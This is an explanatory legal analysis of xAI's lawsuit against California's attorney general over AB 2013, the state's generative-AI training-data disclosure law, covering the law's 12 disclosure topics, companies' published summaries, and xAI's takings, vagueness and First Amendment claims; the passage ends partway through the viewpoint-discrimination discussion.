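# xAI v. Bonta: the challenge to California's AI training-data transparency law

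## What does AB 2013 require, and how did the lawsuit come about?

AB 2013 is a California law that requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, to publish a summary of its training data. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Three days earlier xAI, the Elon Musk company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it. (xAI merged with SpaceX in 2026, and some documents call it SpaceXAI.) In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block the law during the lawsuit, so developers must comply in the meantime. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. That court heard argument on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

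### Who has to publish, and when

The act added two sections to California's Civil Code. Section 3110 contains the definitions, and section 3111 imposes the disclosure duty. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces both.

A developer is any person, partnership, corporation or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. This excludes systems built for a hospital's medical staff or only for a company's own affiliates. Substantial modification includes fine-tuning someone else's model, which means training it further for a particular job, if the change materially affects what the model does or how well it does it. The law exempts neither small companies nor open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

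The duty covers generative systems released since 1 January 2022, whether or not users pay for them. ChatGPT came out that November, so the law covers nearly every chatbot that people now use. Developers had until 1 January 2026 to post documentation for systems already available. Since then, they must post it before each new release and each substantial modification, including one that results from retraining. "Training" includes testing, validating and fine-tuning, so developers must also document the data they use to check a model.

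AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity (such as detecting intrusions or fraud), systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace, and systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes and offered only to a federal entity. The legislature amended section 3111 in a 2025 code-maintenance bill, but the text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) imposes the same duties.

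### The 12 topics

The developer must post its documentation on its own website, and the core of it is a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The act lists 12 topics for that summary in no obvious order. They are easier to follow when sorted by the question a reader might ask:

- Where did the data come from? The developer must give the sources or owners of the datasets, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain material under copyright, trademark or patent or sit entirely in the public domain.
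- What is in the datasets? Here the topics are the number of data points, the types of data points, whether there is any personal information, and whether there is any aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers, with identities removed).
- What did the developer do with the data? It must describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, whether it cleaned or otherwise modified them and why, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning artificial data that mimics the statistical properties of real data.
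- When? The developer must give the period of collection, with a notice if collection continues, and the dates on which it first used the datasets.

Six of the 12 topics begin with "whether", so a developer can answer them largely with a yes or a no. Developers may give numbers in general ranges and use estimates for datasets that keep changing. For data without labels, "types of data points" means only their general characteristics. The four topics that ask for real description are sources, purpose, number and types. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI singled out these four in its complaint as exposing its trade secrets.

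The act does not require developers to disclose the datasets themselves, their algorithms or their source code. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, makes the point about algorithms and source code at the front of its amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. The act also does not expressly require a list of individual works. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings might learn of a dataset and a collection period, but she would have to check for the drawing herself.

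The act leaves unclear how much detail is enough. It does not define "high-level" and has no provision for protecting trade secrets, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. The 12 topics follow the phrase "including, but not limited to", so they appear to be a minimum. Lawyers already disagree about the first topic. The law firm ECJ asks whether a list of sources would be enough if it didn't show which source supplied which dataset, and regards a single collective summary as arguably contrary to the act's text and purpose. As of January 2026, the attorney general had issued no guidance that would settle this, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

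Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, first proposed requiring a description of each dataset. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), committee staff worried that even if no single answer revealed anything proprietary, all the answers together might let a competitor infer what had gone into a model. They proposed "high-level summary of the datasets" to avoid that. Legislators also narrowed the bill from all AI to generative AI and cut back other requirements. An early version would have required sample values from the datasets, a description of any cleaning, and the dates of both first and last use. None of these requirements survived in that form. This history suggests that the law does not demand fine detail, but it does not establish how much detail a developer must provide.

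### What the legislature wanted from it

Irwin presented the bill as consumer protection. She told the committee that people had valid questions about how companies make AI systems, and that confidence had to start with the choice of training data. She said consumers could use the summaries to decide whether to trust a system, compare it with competitors, or guard against its weaknesses. The committee's analysis applied the same argument to businesses buying AI products and to people who hand over sensitive information in exchange for a service.

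The committees also had other purposes in mind. The Assembly analysis cites a Stanford study that found 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a widely used set of training images, and press reports that large developers had considered breaking copyright rules to get more text. Staff added in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) that openness about training data helps to identify bias, deal with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true), and expose privacy and copyright problems. The act's 12 topics address some of these aims more directly than others. For instance, developers must disclose whether a dataset contains personal information, but the act doesn't ask them about bias.

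Industry groups objected early, on grounds that xAI would later raise in court. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition, argued that a developer's choice of data helps set it apart from competitors and that the bill did not protect trade secrets. It also doubted that the disclosures would help buyers, since knowing a model's training data does not tell them whether the model will do a particular job well. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill's phrase "but not be limited to" left companies unsure what the state expected. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, cautioned that disclosures technical enough for engineers would be useless to most of the public, and that the bill did not specify which audience they should serve.

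The bill still passed without opposition, 38–0 in the Senate and 75–0 in the Assembly, according to *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk* by Transparency Coalition, which had lobbied for the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024.

### A duty without a penalty clause

The act sets no fine and does not designate an enforcer. The Assembly committee expected it to be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under that law, a company's violation of another statute in the course of business can count as an unlawful practice, and the attorney general can seek an injunction and civil penalties in court. A developer that posts nothing, or posts a summary the state considers too thin, could therefore be sued even though section 3111 itself does not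 provide for lawsuits.

The industry coalition asked legislators to rule out private lawsuits. The committee thought this unnecessary, and the act doesn't address such suits. Sokhansanj expects the attorney general, who had brought no case under the act by January 2026, to do most of the enforcing. In line with the committee's prediction, the state's Justice Department has since asked for money from the Unfair Competition Law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty, according to Popular AI.

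### How much the published summaries reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries when the act took effect. OpenAI's is short and touches on each of the 12 topics, while Anthropic's is more structured, according to a separate alert from Goodwin (2026). The illustrator's question is a fair way to test such summaries, one topic at a time.

OpenAI sorts the data sources for all its systems into a few broad groups: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The public material may well include the illustrator's website, but she cannot tell from the category. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, a blog post by a hostile critic, describes Anthropic's summary as vague and limited to practices already well known in the industry, such as an unspecified amount of web scraping. Sokhansanj, who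 has no quarrel with the companies, also calls both summaries high-level and general, especially OpenAI's.

xAI's position takes some untangling, because the company has published several documents that are easy to confuse. Popular AI describes a California disclosure in which xAI, too, names broad groups, among them public internet data and third-party material. But the link it gives leads to the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework that xAI (2025) last updated on 30 December. That is a policy on catastrophic risk, which xAI wrote to comply with a different California statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. xAI cited the same framework in the background pages on AB 2013 of xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), so the company may have put its training-data summary in that file. The framework's title and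 stated scope concern safety, and nobody should take it as a whole for an AB 2013 disclosure.

xAI's disclosures under European law give firmer evidence of what it will reveal about its sources. The European Union's AI Act requires a summary of training content on a standard form. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), xAI wrote that it had obtained data from third parties "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts" and that it runs its own web crawler. A later version, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 Update for Grok 4.6*, adds that the third-party data includes licensed visual content and creator-sourced content. This is slightly more useful to an illustrator, though the summary still names no licensor.

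OpenAI is more concrete about the collection period, which it says began around 2018. The illustrator can at least tell that a drawing she put online in 2020 falls within that period. But the date covers OpenAI's systems together, so she can't tell when the company gathered the data for any one model.

AB 2013 lets developers give the size of their training data in general ranges and does not say how wide those ranges may be. The European form also uses ranges, and Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares 11 of the filings. Grok 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both fall in the top band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), but so does SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only three billion parameters. If California accepts bands like these, a developer can answer the size question without revealing much about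 scale to rivals or anyone else.

Synthetic data is the topic on which readers get a full answer, because the act requires developers to disclose only whether they used it. OpenAI lists it among its sources, and xAI reported using it on the European form.

### From complaint to appeal

xAI makes three constitutional claims. The first is that AB 2013 is a taking, a government appropriation of private property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires, because it strips xAI's trade secrets of their value. The second is that the act compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. The third is that it is so vague that it violates due process. In its motion xAI attacked the act as vague on its face, meaning for everyone, and made the other two claims as applied to xAI itself. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a case page from the Center for AI and Digital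 Policy, which supports the law, is the main source for this chronology:

- 29 December 2025: xAI files its complaint in the federal district court for the Central District of California, seeking a declaration that AB 2013 is unconstitutional and a permanent injunction.
- 16 January 2026: xAI moves for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block enforcement while the lawsuit continues.
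- 2 February: Bonta opposes the motion.
- 23 February: the hearing date in xAI's notice of motion, before Judge Jesus Bernal in Riverside.
- 4 March: Bernal denies the injunction.
- 17 March: the appeal begins in the Ninth Circuit, as case 26-1591. Bernal later pauses the district court case until the appeal is over.
- Mid-May: xAI files its opening brief.
- 15 July: Bonta files his answering brief. Outside groups that support the law file theirs on 22 July.
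- 4 September: xAI files its reply, which closes the briefing.

Bernal had also asked about the state's enforcement plans before he ruled. In early March, xAI complained that California's response to a court order did not meet its obligation to say whether it planned any enforcement action, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026).

### What xAI had to show

A court can grant a preliminary injunction before trial, on limited evidence, and the order can suspend a law that a legislature has passed. Courts therefore require a strong showing from the plaintiff. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the plaintiff must show that it is likely to succeed on the merits (to win its legal claim), that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the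 public interest. Harm is irreparable if a later judgment or payment could not undo it. For example, a court cannot restore the secrecy of a trade secret after it has been published.

A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that both success on the merits and irreparable harm are likely, not just possible. In *Winter*, the Court rejected a looser rule under which a possibility of irreparable harm could be enough. The Ninth Circuit relaxes the first requirement somewhat by accepting "serious questions" on the merits when the hardships tip sharply toward the plaintiff, but the plaintiff must still show likely irreparable harm and satisfy the public-interest test.

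In constitutional cases, the first requirement, likely success on the merits, tends to decide the rest, because a plaintiff who is likely to prove a violation of its rights can usually show irreparable harm as well. xAI's lawyers therefore devoted about 14 pages of their motion to the merits and little more than one to everything else. Bernal accepted that xAI had standing, meaning a sufficient stake to bring the case, but found that it had not shown likely success on any of its three claims. That finding was a prediction based on an early record, so xAI can lose the appeal and still win the lawsuit if it later produces evidence or arguments that the March record lacked.

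## Does the law take xAI's trade secrets, and is it too vague?

To win its takings claim, xAI must show that it owns a trade secret, that AB 2013 takes it, and that California offers no compensation. So far it has not met the first requirement, because it did not persuade Bernal that anything the act makes it publish is a secret.

### What xAI says is secret

In its motion, xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning and refining them. Its strongest argument is about sources, which it illustrated with legal data. Every developer thinks of court websites, but fewer may think of Justia, a free library of legal materials, or the Government Publishing Office. A developer that does might end up with a better legal model, and a rival that learned those two names could collect the same material. According to the trade news site PPC Land, xAI's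 complaint said that if OpenAI discovered xAI was using an important dataset OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it.

xAI argues that its trade secret is the mixture of data it uses, including which sources it chose and how it balances text, images and audio. Anyone can visit Justia, so the site itself can't be the secret, but xAI relies on earlier decisions in which courts protected novel combinations of public information.

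xAI's arguments about dataset size and cleaning are weaker. xAI says that rivals who knew how much data it had could work out what they lacked. But a total doesn't identify what is missing, and the act allows developers to give general ranges. The act also requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned their data and for what purpose, but not the method, which is what a rival would want to know.

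A company must also guard its secrets, and xAI described its safeguards in detail. Its employees sign confidentiality terms, only staff who need the datasets know where they are stored, and its systems alert security when someone opens or moves certain datasets. xAI also cited orders in other lawsuits that restricted access to training data, including "attorneys' eyes only" labels in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity. Those orders suggest that judges regard training data as valuable, but they protected the data itself, which AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose.

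### Per se and regulatory takings

xAI argues that the act takes its secrets under either of two legal theories. A per se taking is an outright appropriation or physical invasion of property, and an owner who proves one need not go through any balancing test. xAI's main authority is *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court found a per se taking in a California rule that let union organizers onto farms. The rule had taken away the growers' right to keep people out. xAI argues that this right matters even more for a trade secret. A grower who has to admit organizers still has a farm, but a company that has to publish a secret no longer has a secret.

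The theory has little support, though the comparison is clever. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) says he knows of no one who has won a per se takings claim over a trade secret. He points out that publication destroys a secret without transferring it to a new owner, which makes it hard to call appropriation. California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, which a developer is free to decline.

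A further obstacle is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), a case about drug prices. The court refused to apply the per se rule to intangible property such as trade secrets, according to xAI's own *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed to support the drug makers' petition to the Supreme Court. A three-judge panel ordinarily has to follow an earlier panel, so xAI will probably need a higher court to revive this theory.

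A regulatory taking is a rule that leaves the owner in possession but interferes with the property so heavily that the government ought to pay. Courts decide such claims by weighing the factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978):

- the economic harm to the owner
- the character of the government's action
- the owner's "investment-backed expectations", roughly what it could fairly count on when it spent the money

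On economic harm, xAI says that publication would wipe out its competitive edge. On the character of the act, it says that the act mainly benefits competitors. Like the industry coalition in 2024, it doubts that facts about datasets help consumers. Hattingh disagrees. Collection dates, for instance, can show users that a model's knowledge is out of date, and researchers can use information about sources to judge whether someone might have planted harmful data or whether a model was trained on the questions in a test.

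xAI is on firmer ground when it complains that the act gives a developer no way to mark anything as confidential. California's statute on catastrophic AI risk lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj notes, so the legislature knew how to write such a provision. Hattingh also accepts that disclosure to a regulator, in place of the public, might serve part of the state's purpose.

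### What could xAI expect in 2023?

The expectations factor matters most in trade-secret cases because of *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). In that case the Supreme Court recognized trade secrets as property under the Takings Clause, then asked whether the owner could reasonably have expected them to stay confidential. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides to register them for sale. The rules on what the agency could do with such data had changed over the years, so the Court's answer depended on which rules were in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

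Between 1972 and 1978, a company could label the data it submitted a trade secret, and federal law guaranteed its confidentiality. The Court held that disclosing that data could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because by then Congress had provided for disclosure and the company knew the terms. It also had no claim for data submitted before 1972, when the law did not guarantee confidentiality.

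Dates matter a good deal for xAI, too. It began developing models in March and April 2023. Irwin introduced her bill in January 2024, and Newsom signed it that September. By then xAI had released Grok-1, first to a limited group in November 2023, and Grok-2, in August 2024. It released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 that July.

The act applies to all four. xAI objects that it is retroactive to January 2022, but xAI had no models in 2022, so the objection has some force, but only for Grok-1 and Grok-2. xAI built Grok-1 before anyone had proposed the disclosure duty, and it can't undo the release. Sokhansanj thinks this retroactivity could strengthen the takings claim, and Hattingh thinks it weakens the state's argument that disclosure is just a condition of entering the market.

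Grok-3 and Grok-4 look more like Monsanto's data from after 1978, since xAI released them knowing what the act would require. xAI could answer that it trained them partly on datasets it acquired in 2023, but it would need evidence.

Even for Grok-1, xAI lacks the kind of promise that helped Monsanto, so it relies on the general protection of trade secrets in state and federal law. Hattingh replies that states have also long required companies to disclose information, and that California already does so for cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. In his view, a company investing in a new and barely regulated field in 2023 could not reasonably assume that it would stay that way.

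*Monsanto* also poses a problem for xAI's request for an injunction. The Supreme Court overturned an injunction in that case because the company could sue the federal government for compensation. xAI argues that it needs an injunction because California has provided no way to compensate it. If a court found that xAI could claim payment afterward, a taking by itself might not justify blocking the act.

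### The Oregon drug-price case

*Stolfi* concerned an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report to a state agency how and why they set their prices. The agency publishes the information unless it is a confidential trade secret, according to an amicus brief for California by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026). The agency can disclose even trade secrets if it decides that the public interest calls for it.

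The drug makers argued that this put their secrets at risk and amounted to a taking, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim. As xAI summarizes the decision, the court accepted that the law might force manufacturers to disclose trade secrets but held that they had no reasonable expectation of keeping them secret, because they had chosen to work in a highly regulated industry. The court also weighed against them the fact that Oregon had not physically invaded any property.

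California then used the same reasoning against xAI. It acknowledged that "generative AI is novel" but said that xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny". xAI replied that if this were the law, no trade secret would be safe. It pointed out that pesticide makers had been regulated for decades when the Supreme Court ruled partly in their favor in *Monsanto*. It also cited *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the federal First Circuit appeals court protected the secret ingredients of cigarettes, even though few industries are more heavily regulated than tobacco.

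xAI's use of *Monsanto* is a little selective. The promise of confidentiality protected the data from 1972 to 1978. For the earlier data, the Supreme Court treated long-standing regulation of pesticides as a reason to expect disclosure, much as the Ninth Circuit did with drugs. *Reilly* helps xAI more, but it doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit, and it concerned the ingredients of particular products. xAI's lawyers did compare training data to ingredients at the February hearing, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. A high-level summary may be a good deal less exact than a list of ingredients, however.

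xAI might do better to accept *Stolfi* and argue that its own situation is different. Drug makers entered an industry that governments already regulated closely. Developers of generative AI in 2023 did not, and it is a considerable stretch from an industry under heavy regulation to one that should have seen regulation coming. Oregon's agency also decides case by case whether to publish a secret, whereas AB 2013 requires the developer to post its summary directly. xAI drew this second contrast in its motion.

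### Would a summary reveal a secret?

All of this assumes that the act requires xAI to reveal a trade secret. But in California's opposition, filed on 2 February, Bonta said that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

For example, Hattingh writes, if xAI has invented a better rule for filtering its data, it can state that it filters its data without revealing the rule. He adds that giving a clue to a secret, or even a partial glimpse of it, is not enough for a per se taking. xAI would have to connect the topics in the act more directly to something it owns.

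Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but thought xAI unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled" (order quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). He blamed xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

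PPC Land (2026) gives the fullest account of his reasons. The Ninth Circuit requires a company to identify its trade secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. xAI had said that differences between developers' datasets matter, but conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It had not alleged that its datasets were unique or meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The legal-data example has the same weakness, because it concerns what "some" developers might do, and xAI never said that it used Justia.

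Courts let companies file trade secrets under seal so that they don't have to reveal them in a public complaint, and the protective orders that xAI cited show judges protecting training data in a similar way. Three weeks after the ruling, in a Supreme Court brief in a different case, xAI referred to its "unique datasets" and to a "unique combination of training data". Bernal had looked for this kind of statement, but the brief gave no particulars.

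On appeal, xAI called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Its best reply on this point was already in its motion, where it argued that a rival doesn't need a full account. If a competitor lacks only the name of a source, one line in a summary could be enough. That is a fair reason to doubt that short disclosures are always harmless, but xAI must still show that it has such a source and that the act would require it to disclose the name.

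### "The Internet", or which websites?

The vagueness claim starts from that last uncertainty. Under due process, a law must give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it requires and be specific enough that officials can't enforce it as they please. Courts apply these requirements more strictly to laws that affect speech.

In its complaint xAI asked whether a developer may simply give "the Internet" as a source, or whether it must write something like "state and federal court websites" or the "Library of Congress". It added in its motion that it could not tell whether a high-level summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. It also raised several narrower problems:

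- The act does not define "dataset" or "data point", so a data point could be a single byte or a broad category.
- The duty covers data used to "train" a system, but the summary must cover datasets used in its "development", which xAI says is a much larger group.
- A developer must explain how its datasets further the system's purpose. It might have to set out its internal strategy, or it might be able to say that the data makes the model better.

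California answered that the statute gives enough guidance. Bernal held that the record was too limited to show that xAI would probably win, though he did not find the act clear in every respect. According to PPC Land, he was unpersuaded by the objection to the word "dataset", since xAI had used it throughout its own complaint without apparent trouble. He also noted that under Ninth Circuit precedent a list of requirements is not vague just because it is not exhaustive. He left open whether the act covers systems a developer licenses from someone else, because xAI had not alleged that it runs any.

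These are reasonable answers to the narrower problems, but they don't settle whether a developer may describe a dataset as "the Internet". xAI could know exactly what a dataset is and still not know how much detail its description needs.

### The dispute over enforcement plans

xAI posted a disclosure in December as a precaution but feared that the state would find it inadequate. The attorney general could have settled the question for xAI by saying whether the disclosure was good enough. California would not rule out enforcement, though it also argued that xAI lacked standing to sue.

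After the February hearing, Bernal asked the state about its plans, and the state responded in a filing on 27 February. xAI objected on 2 March that the answer was inadequate (Weld, 2026, *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*). Two days later Bernal held that xAI had standing because it had disclosed something, it plainly wanted to disclose no more, and the state had declined to disavow enforcement, which together created a credible threat.

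California lost on standing because it kept its freedom to act against xAI. It also did not tell developers how much detail they must disclose.

### How the two claims pull against each other

A developer that trained on Justia and considers this a secret loses nothing if it can comply by writing "the Internet". xAI comes close to conceding this. According to Goodwin, xAI objected in its complaint to naming sources "beyond the Internet writ large". It also told the court that its December disclosure revealed no trade secrets, and it treated the act's "whether" questions as a threat only if the state wanted more than a yes or no.

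If the state might reject "the Internet" as an answer, the developer can't tell whether to write "legal websites" or "Justia", which strengthens its vagueness claim. The takings claim improves much less. A rival would learn little from "legal websites" that it couldn't guess, so the takings claim depends on the act requiring the developer to name the site.

xAI can still argue the two claims in the alternative, as plaintiffs often do. But it is asking for a preliminary injunction and has to show that it will probably win. Doubt about what the act means may help to prove that the act is vague. The same doubt makes it harder to prove that the act will probably destroy a secret.

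The more firmly California says that general descriptions are enough, the stronger its defense against both claims, but the less it can later demand. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* observes that xAI's rivals OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries without going to court, which leaves xAI to explain why its situation is different. Sokhansanj expects that burden to grow if the attorney general accepts those summaries, either explicitly or by leaving them unchallenged.

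## Does the law force xAI to speak in breach of the First Amendment?

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, so a law that makes a company publish something has to pass a constitutional test. Courts could apply any of three tests here, and the choice may decide the claim because the tests differ so much in what the state must prove. xAI wants strict scrutiny. California argued in the district court for intermediate scrutiny, and Bernal agreed. Some of the law's outside supporters now want the Ninth Circuit to apply the more lenient Zauderer test.

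### One disclosure under three tests

Consider one of the act's 12 topics, whether a developer's datasets include personal information.

Under strict scrutiny, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. California could claim a compelling interest in privacy, but it would also have to show that less intrusive measures wouldn't work. xAI could suggest several, such as having the state sue developers that break privacy laws, or test chatbots for leaks of personal details and publish the results itself. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, and even a duty to give a one-word answer might fail.

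Intermediate scrutiny comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. Under this test, a law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary to serve it. Courts have often accepted privacy as a substantial interest, and a yes-or-no question is about as narrow as a disclosure can be. California would have more trouble showing that the question directly advances privacy. Almost any training set built from web pages contains some personal information, and if every developer answers yes, the answer won't help anyone choose between them, though a hospital that must account for patient data might still want a written answer.

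*Zauderer* (1985) concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Under the test from that case, a required commercial disclosure must be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the state's interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The duty to disclose whether a dataset contains personal information would pass easily, because the answer is a fact that a developer can state in one line.

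### Compelled facts

xAI begins with the rule that the First Amendment protects people from having to state facts as well as opinions. In its motion, xAI relied on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a law that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of the money reached the charity. It also cited *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centers opposed to abortion post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. In both cases, the Court reasoned that a law requiring someone to deliver a particular message changes the content of what they say. A law based on content normally faces strict scrutiny.

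*Riley* is the closer of the two, because the percentage was a plain fact that donors had good reason to want. But the fundraisers were asking people to support a cause, and the Court held that it couldn't separate the commercial part of their speech from the rest. A summary of datasets isn't part of such an appeal.

Bernal accepted some of this argument. He found the law likely content-based. He also classed it as a direct disclosure requirement because developers must speak to the public, not just report to an agency. PPC Land explains that under *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's decision on Oregon's drug-price law, such requirements generally face strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. The case therefore depended on whether a training-data summary is commercial speech.

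### Is a training-data summary commercial speech?

xAI says it isn't, because the summary does not offer to sell anything. In its Supreme Court brief on the Oregon law, xAI argued that the Court has "defined" commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. It repeated this on appeal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology pointed out that xAI had left out a word. In the decision that xAI quoted, *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Court wrote "usually defined".

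California argues that buyers need the information. In his July brief, Bonta called it "classic commercial speech" because it will help consumers decide whether to use a model "relative to other options on the market", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compared the summaries to ingredient lists and to labels showing where meat comes from.

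*Stolfi* is the state's best authority. The trial judge ruled for the drug makers, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, with Judge Carlos Bea dissenting on the First Amendment, as PYMNTS reported. The majority admitted that the usual definition of commercial speech was a poor fit, because courts had developed it for advertising, which companies choose to do. It still held that the Oregon reports were commercial speech because they gave product-specific economic information about drugs on the market, served consumers' interest in the free flow of commercial information, and had no independent expressive meaning.

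Bernal applied the same approach to AB 2013. He found that the law gives the public information to compare AI models, which is what commercial speech does.

xAI has two replies on appeal. It says that Oregon's law requires reports to a government agency, while AB 2013 requires public statements. This distinction doesn't help much, because the Oregon agency publishes much of what it receives, and Bernal had already treated AB 2013 as the more demanding kind of law. xAI also says that it has no economic motive to make the disclosures. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answered that this would prove too much, since a food company has no economic motive to tell customers about saturated fat either.

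A better reply is that the *Stolfi* test refers to "economic" information. Oregon's reports explain prices, which are plainly economic, but a list of data sources is less obviously so. When Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology applied the test to AB 2013, it quoted the phrase as "product-specific . . . information", omitting "economic". The Ninth Circuit has treated other product facts as commercial speech, including the radiation notices discussed below, so this difference probably does not defeat the state's argument. But the state has to rely on the reasoning in *Stolfi* as well as its result.

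xAI also attacks *Stolfi* itself. If speech is commercial whenever it might affect a purchase, xAI told the Supreme Court, a state could make Rolex explain how it chooses its customers, or make a car company say whether it thinks a competitor's SUV is better than its own. This is a serious objection to the *Stolfi* test, but AB 2013 is not the best law with which to press it. What a developer put into a model is closer to a description of the product than a company's opinion of its rivals.

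The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*, under the name *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and on 22 June the justices asked for the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, took the justices' request as a sign that they are considering the case. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, opposes the Oregon law. Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* lists the petition as pending.

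For now, *Stolfi* binds Bernal and ordinarily binds the three judges hearing xAI's appeal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology wrote in July that a request to suspend the decision was pending. But according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026), the application the group cited only sought more time to file the petition, and Justice Kagan granted it in January.

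### "Intended purpose" and the X Corp. case

xAI's most helpful precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which Elon Musk's social media company won against the same attorney general. California had required social media companies to report on how they moderated hate speech, extremism, misinformation and other contested categories. A trial judge refused a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the law would make companies describe their policies in the state's terms and reveal opinions on politically controversial subjects. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably failed that test.

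Most of AB 2013 is unlike that law. A developer does not take a political position by giving the date it first used a dataset. Bernal distinguished *X Corp.* on this ground. But the Ninth Circuit also distinguished a platform's existing policies, which may be commercial speech, from its "opinions about and reasons for those policies", which are different in kind. For two of the act's 12 topics, developers must give something like reasons: how the datasets further the system's "intended purpose", and the intended purpose of any cleaning of the data.

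xAI objected to both on appeal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replied that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is true of a developer that removes duplicates or spam. It is less clearly true of one that removes material it considers politically slanted. If such a developer had to explain itself, it would be stating a view about which sources are slanted, which comes close to what troubled the court in *X Corp.*

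xAI still faces two difficulties. One is that *Stolfi*, which came later, treated a company's reasons for raising a price as commercial speech, and few things are more internal to a business than those. The other is that a high-level answer may not reveal any opinion. A developer could say that it cleaned its data to improve accuracy and leave it there. And if xAI did win on this point, the other ten topics would not have the same flaw. Lawfare observes that drafting choices in AI transparency laws matter more than many policymakers assume. California could have asked what developers did to their data without asking why, and avoided the problem.

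### Does the law favor a viewpoint?

xAI makes a further argument for strict scrutiny, which is that the law discriminates between viewpoints. The first part of it concerns the exemptions for security, aircraft and national defense systems. In its motion, xAI argued that California had decided that some ideas are important enough to keep secret, while training data for, say, creative writing is not. This is a weak argument. The exemptions depend on what a system does and who uses it, and the developer's opinions make no difference. If xAI released a system whose only purpose was to detect network intrusions, that system would be exempt too.

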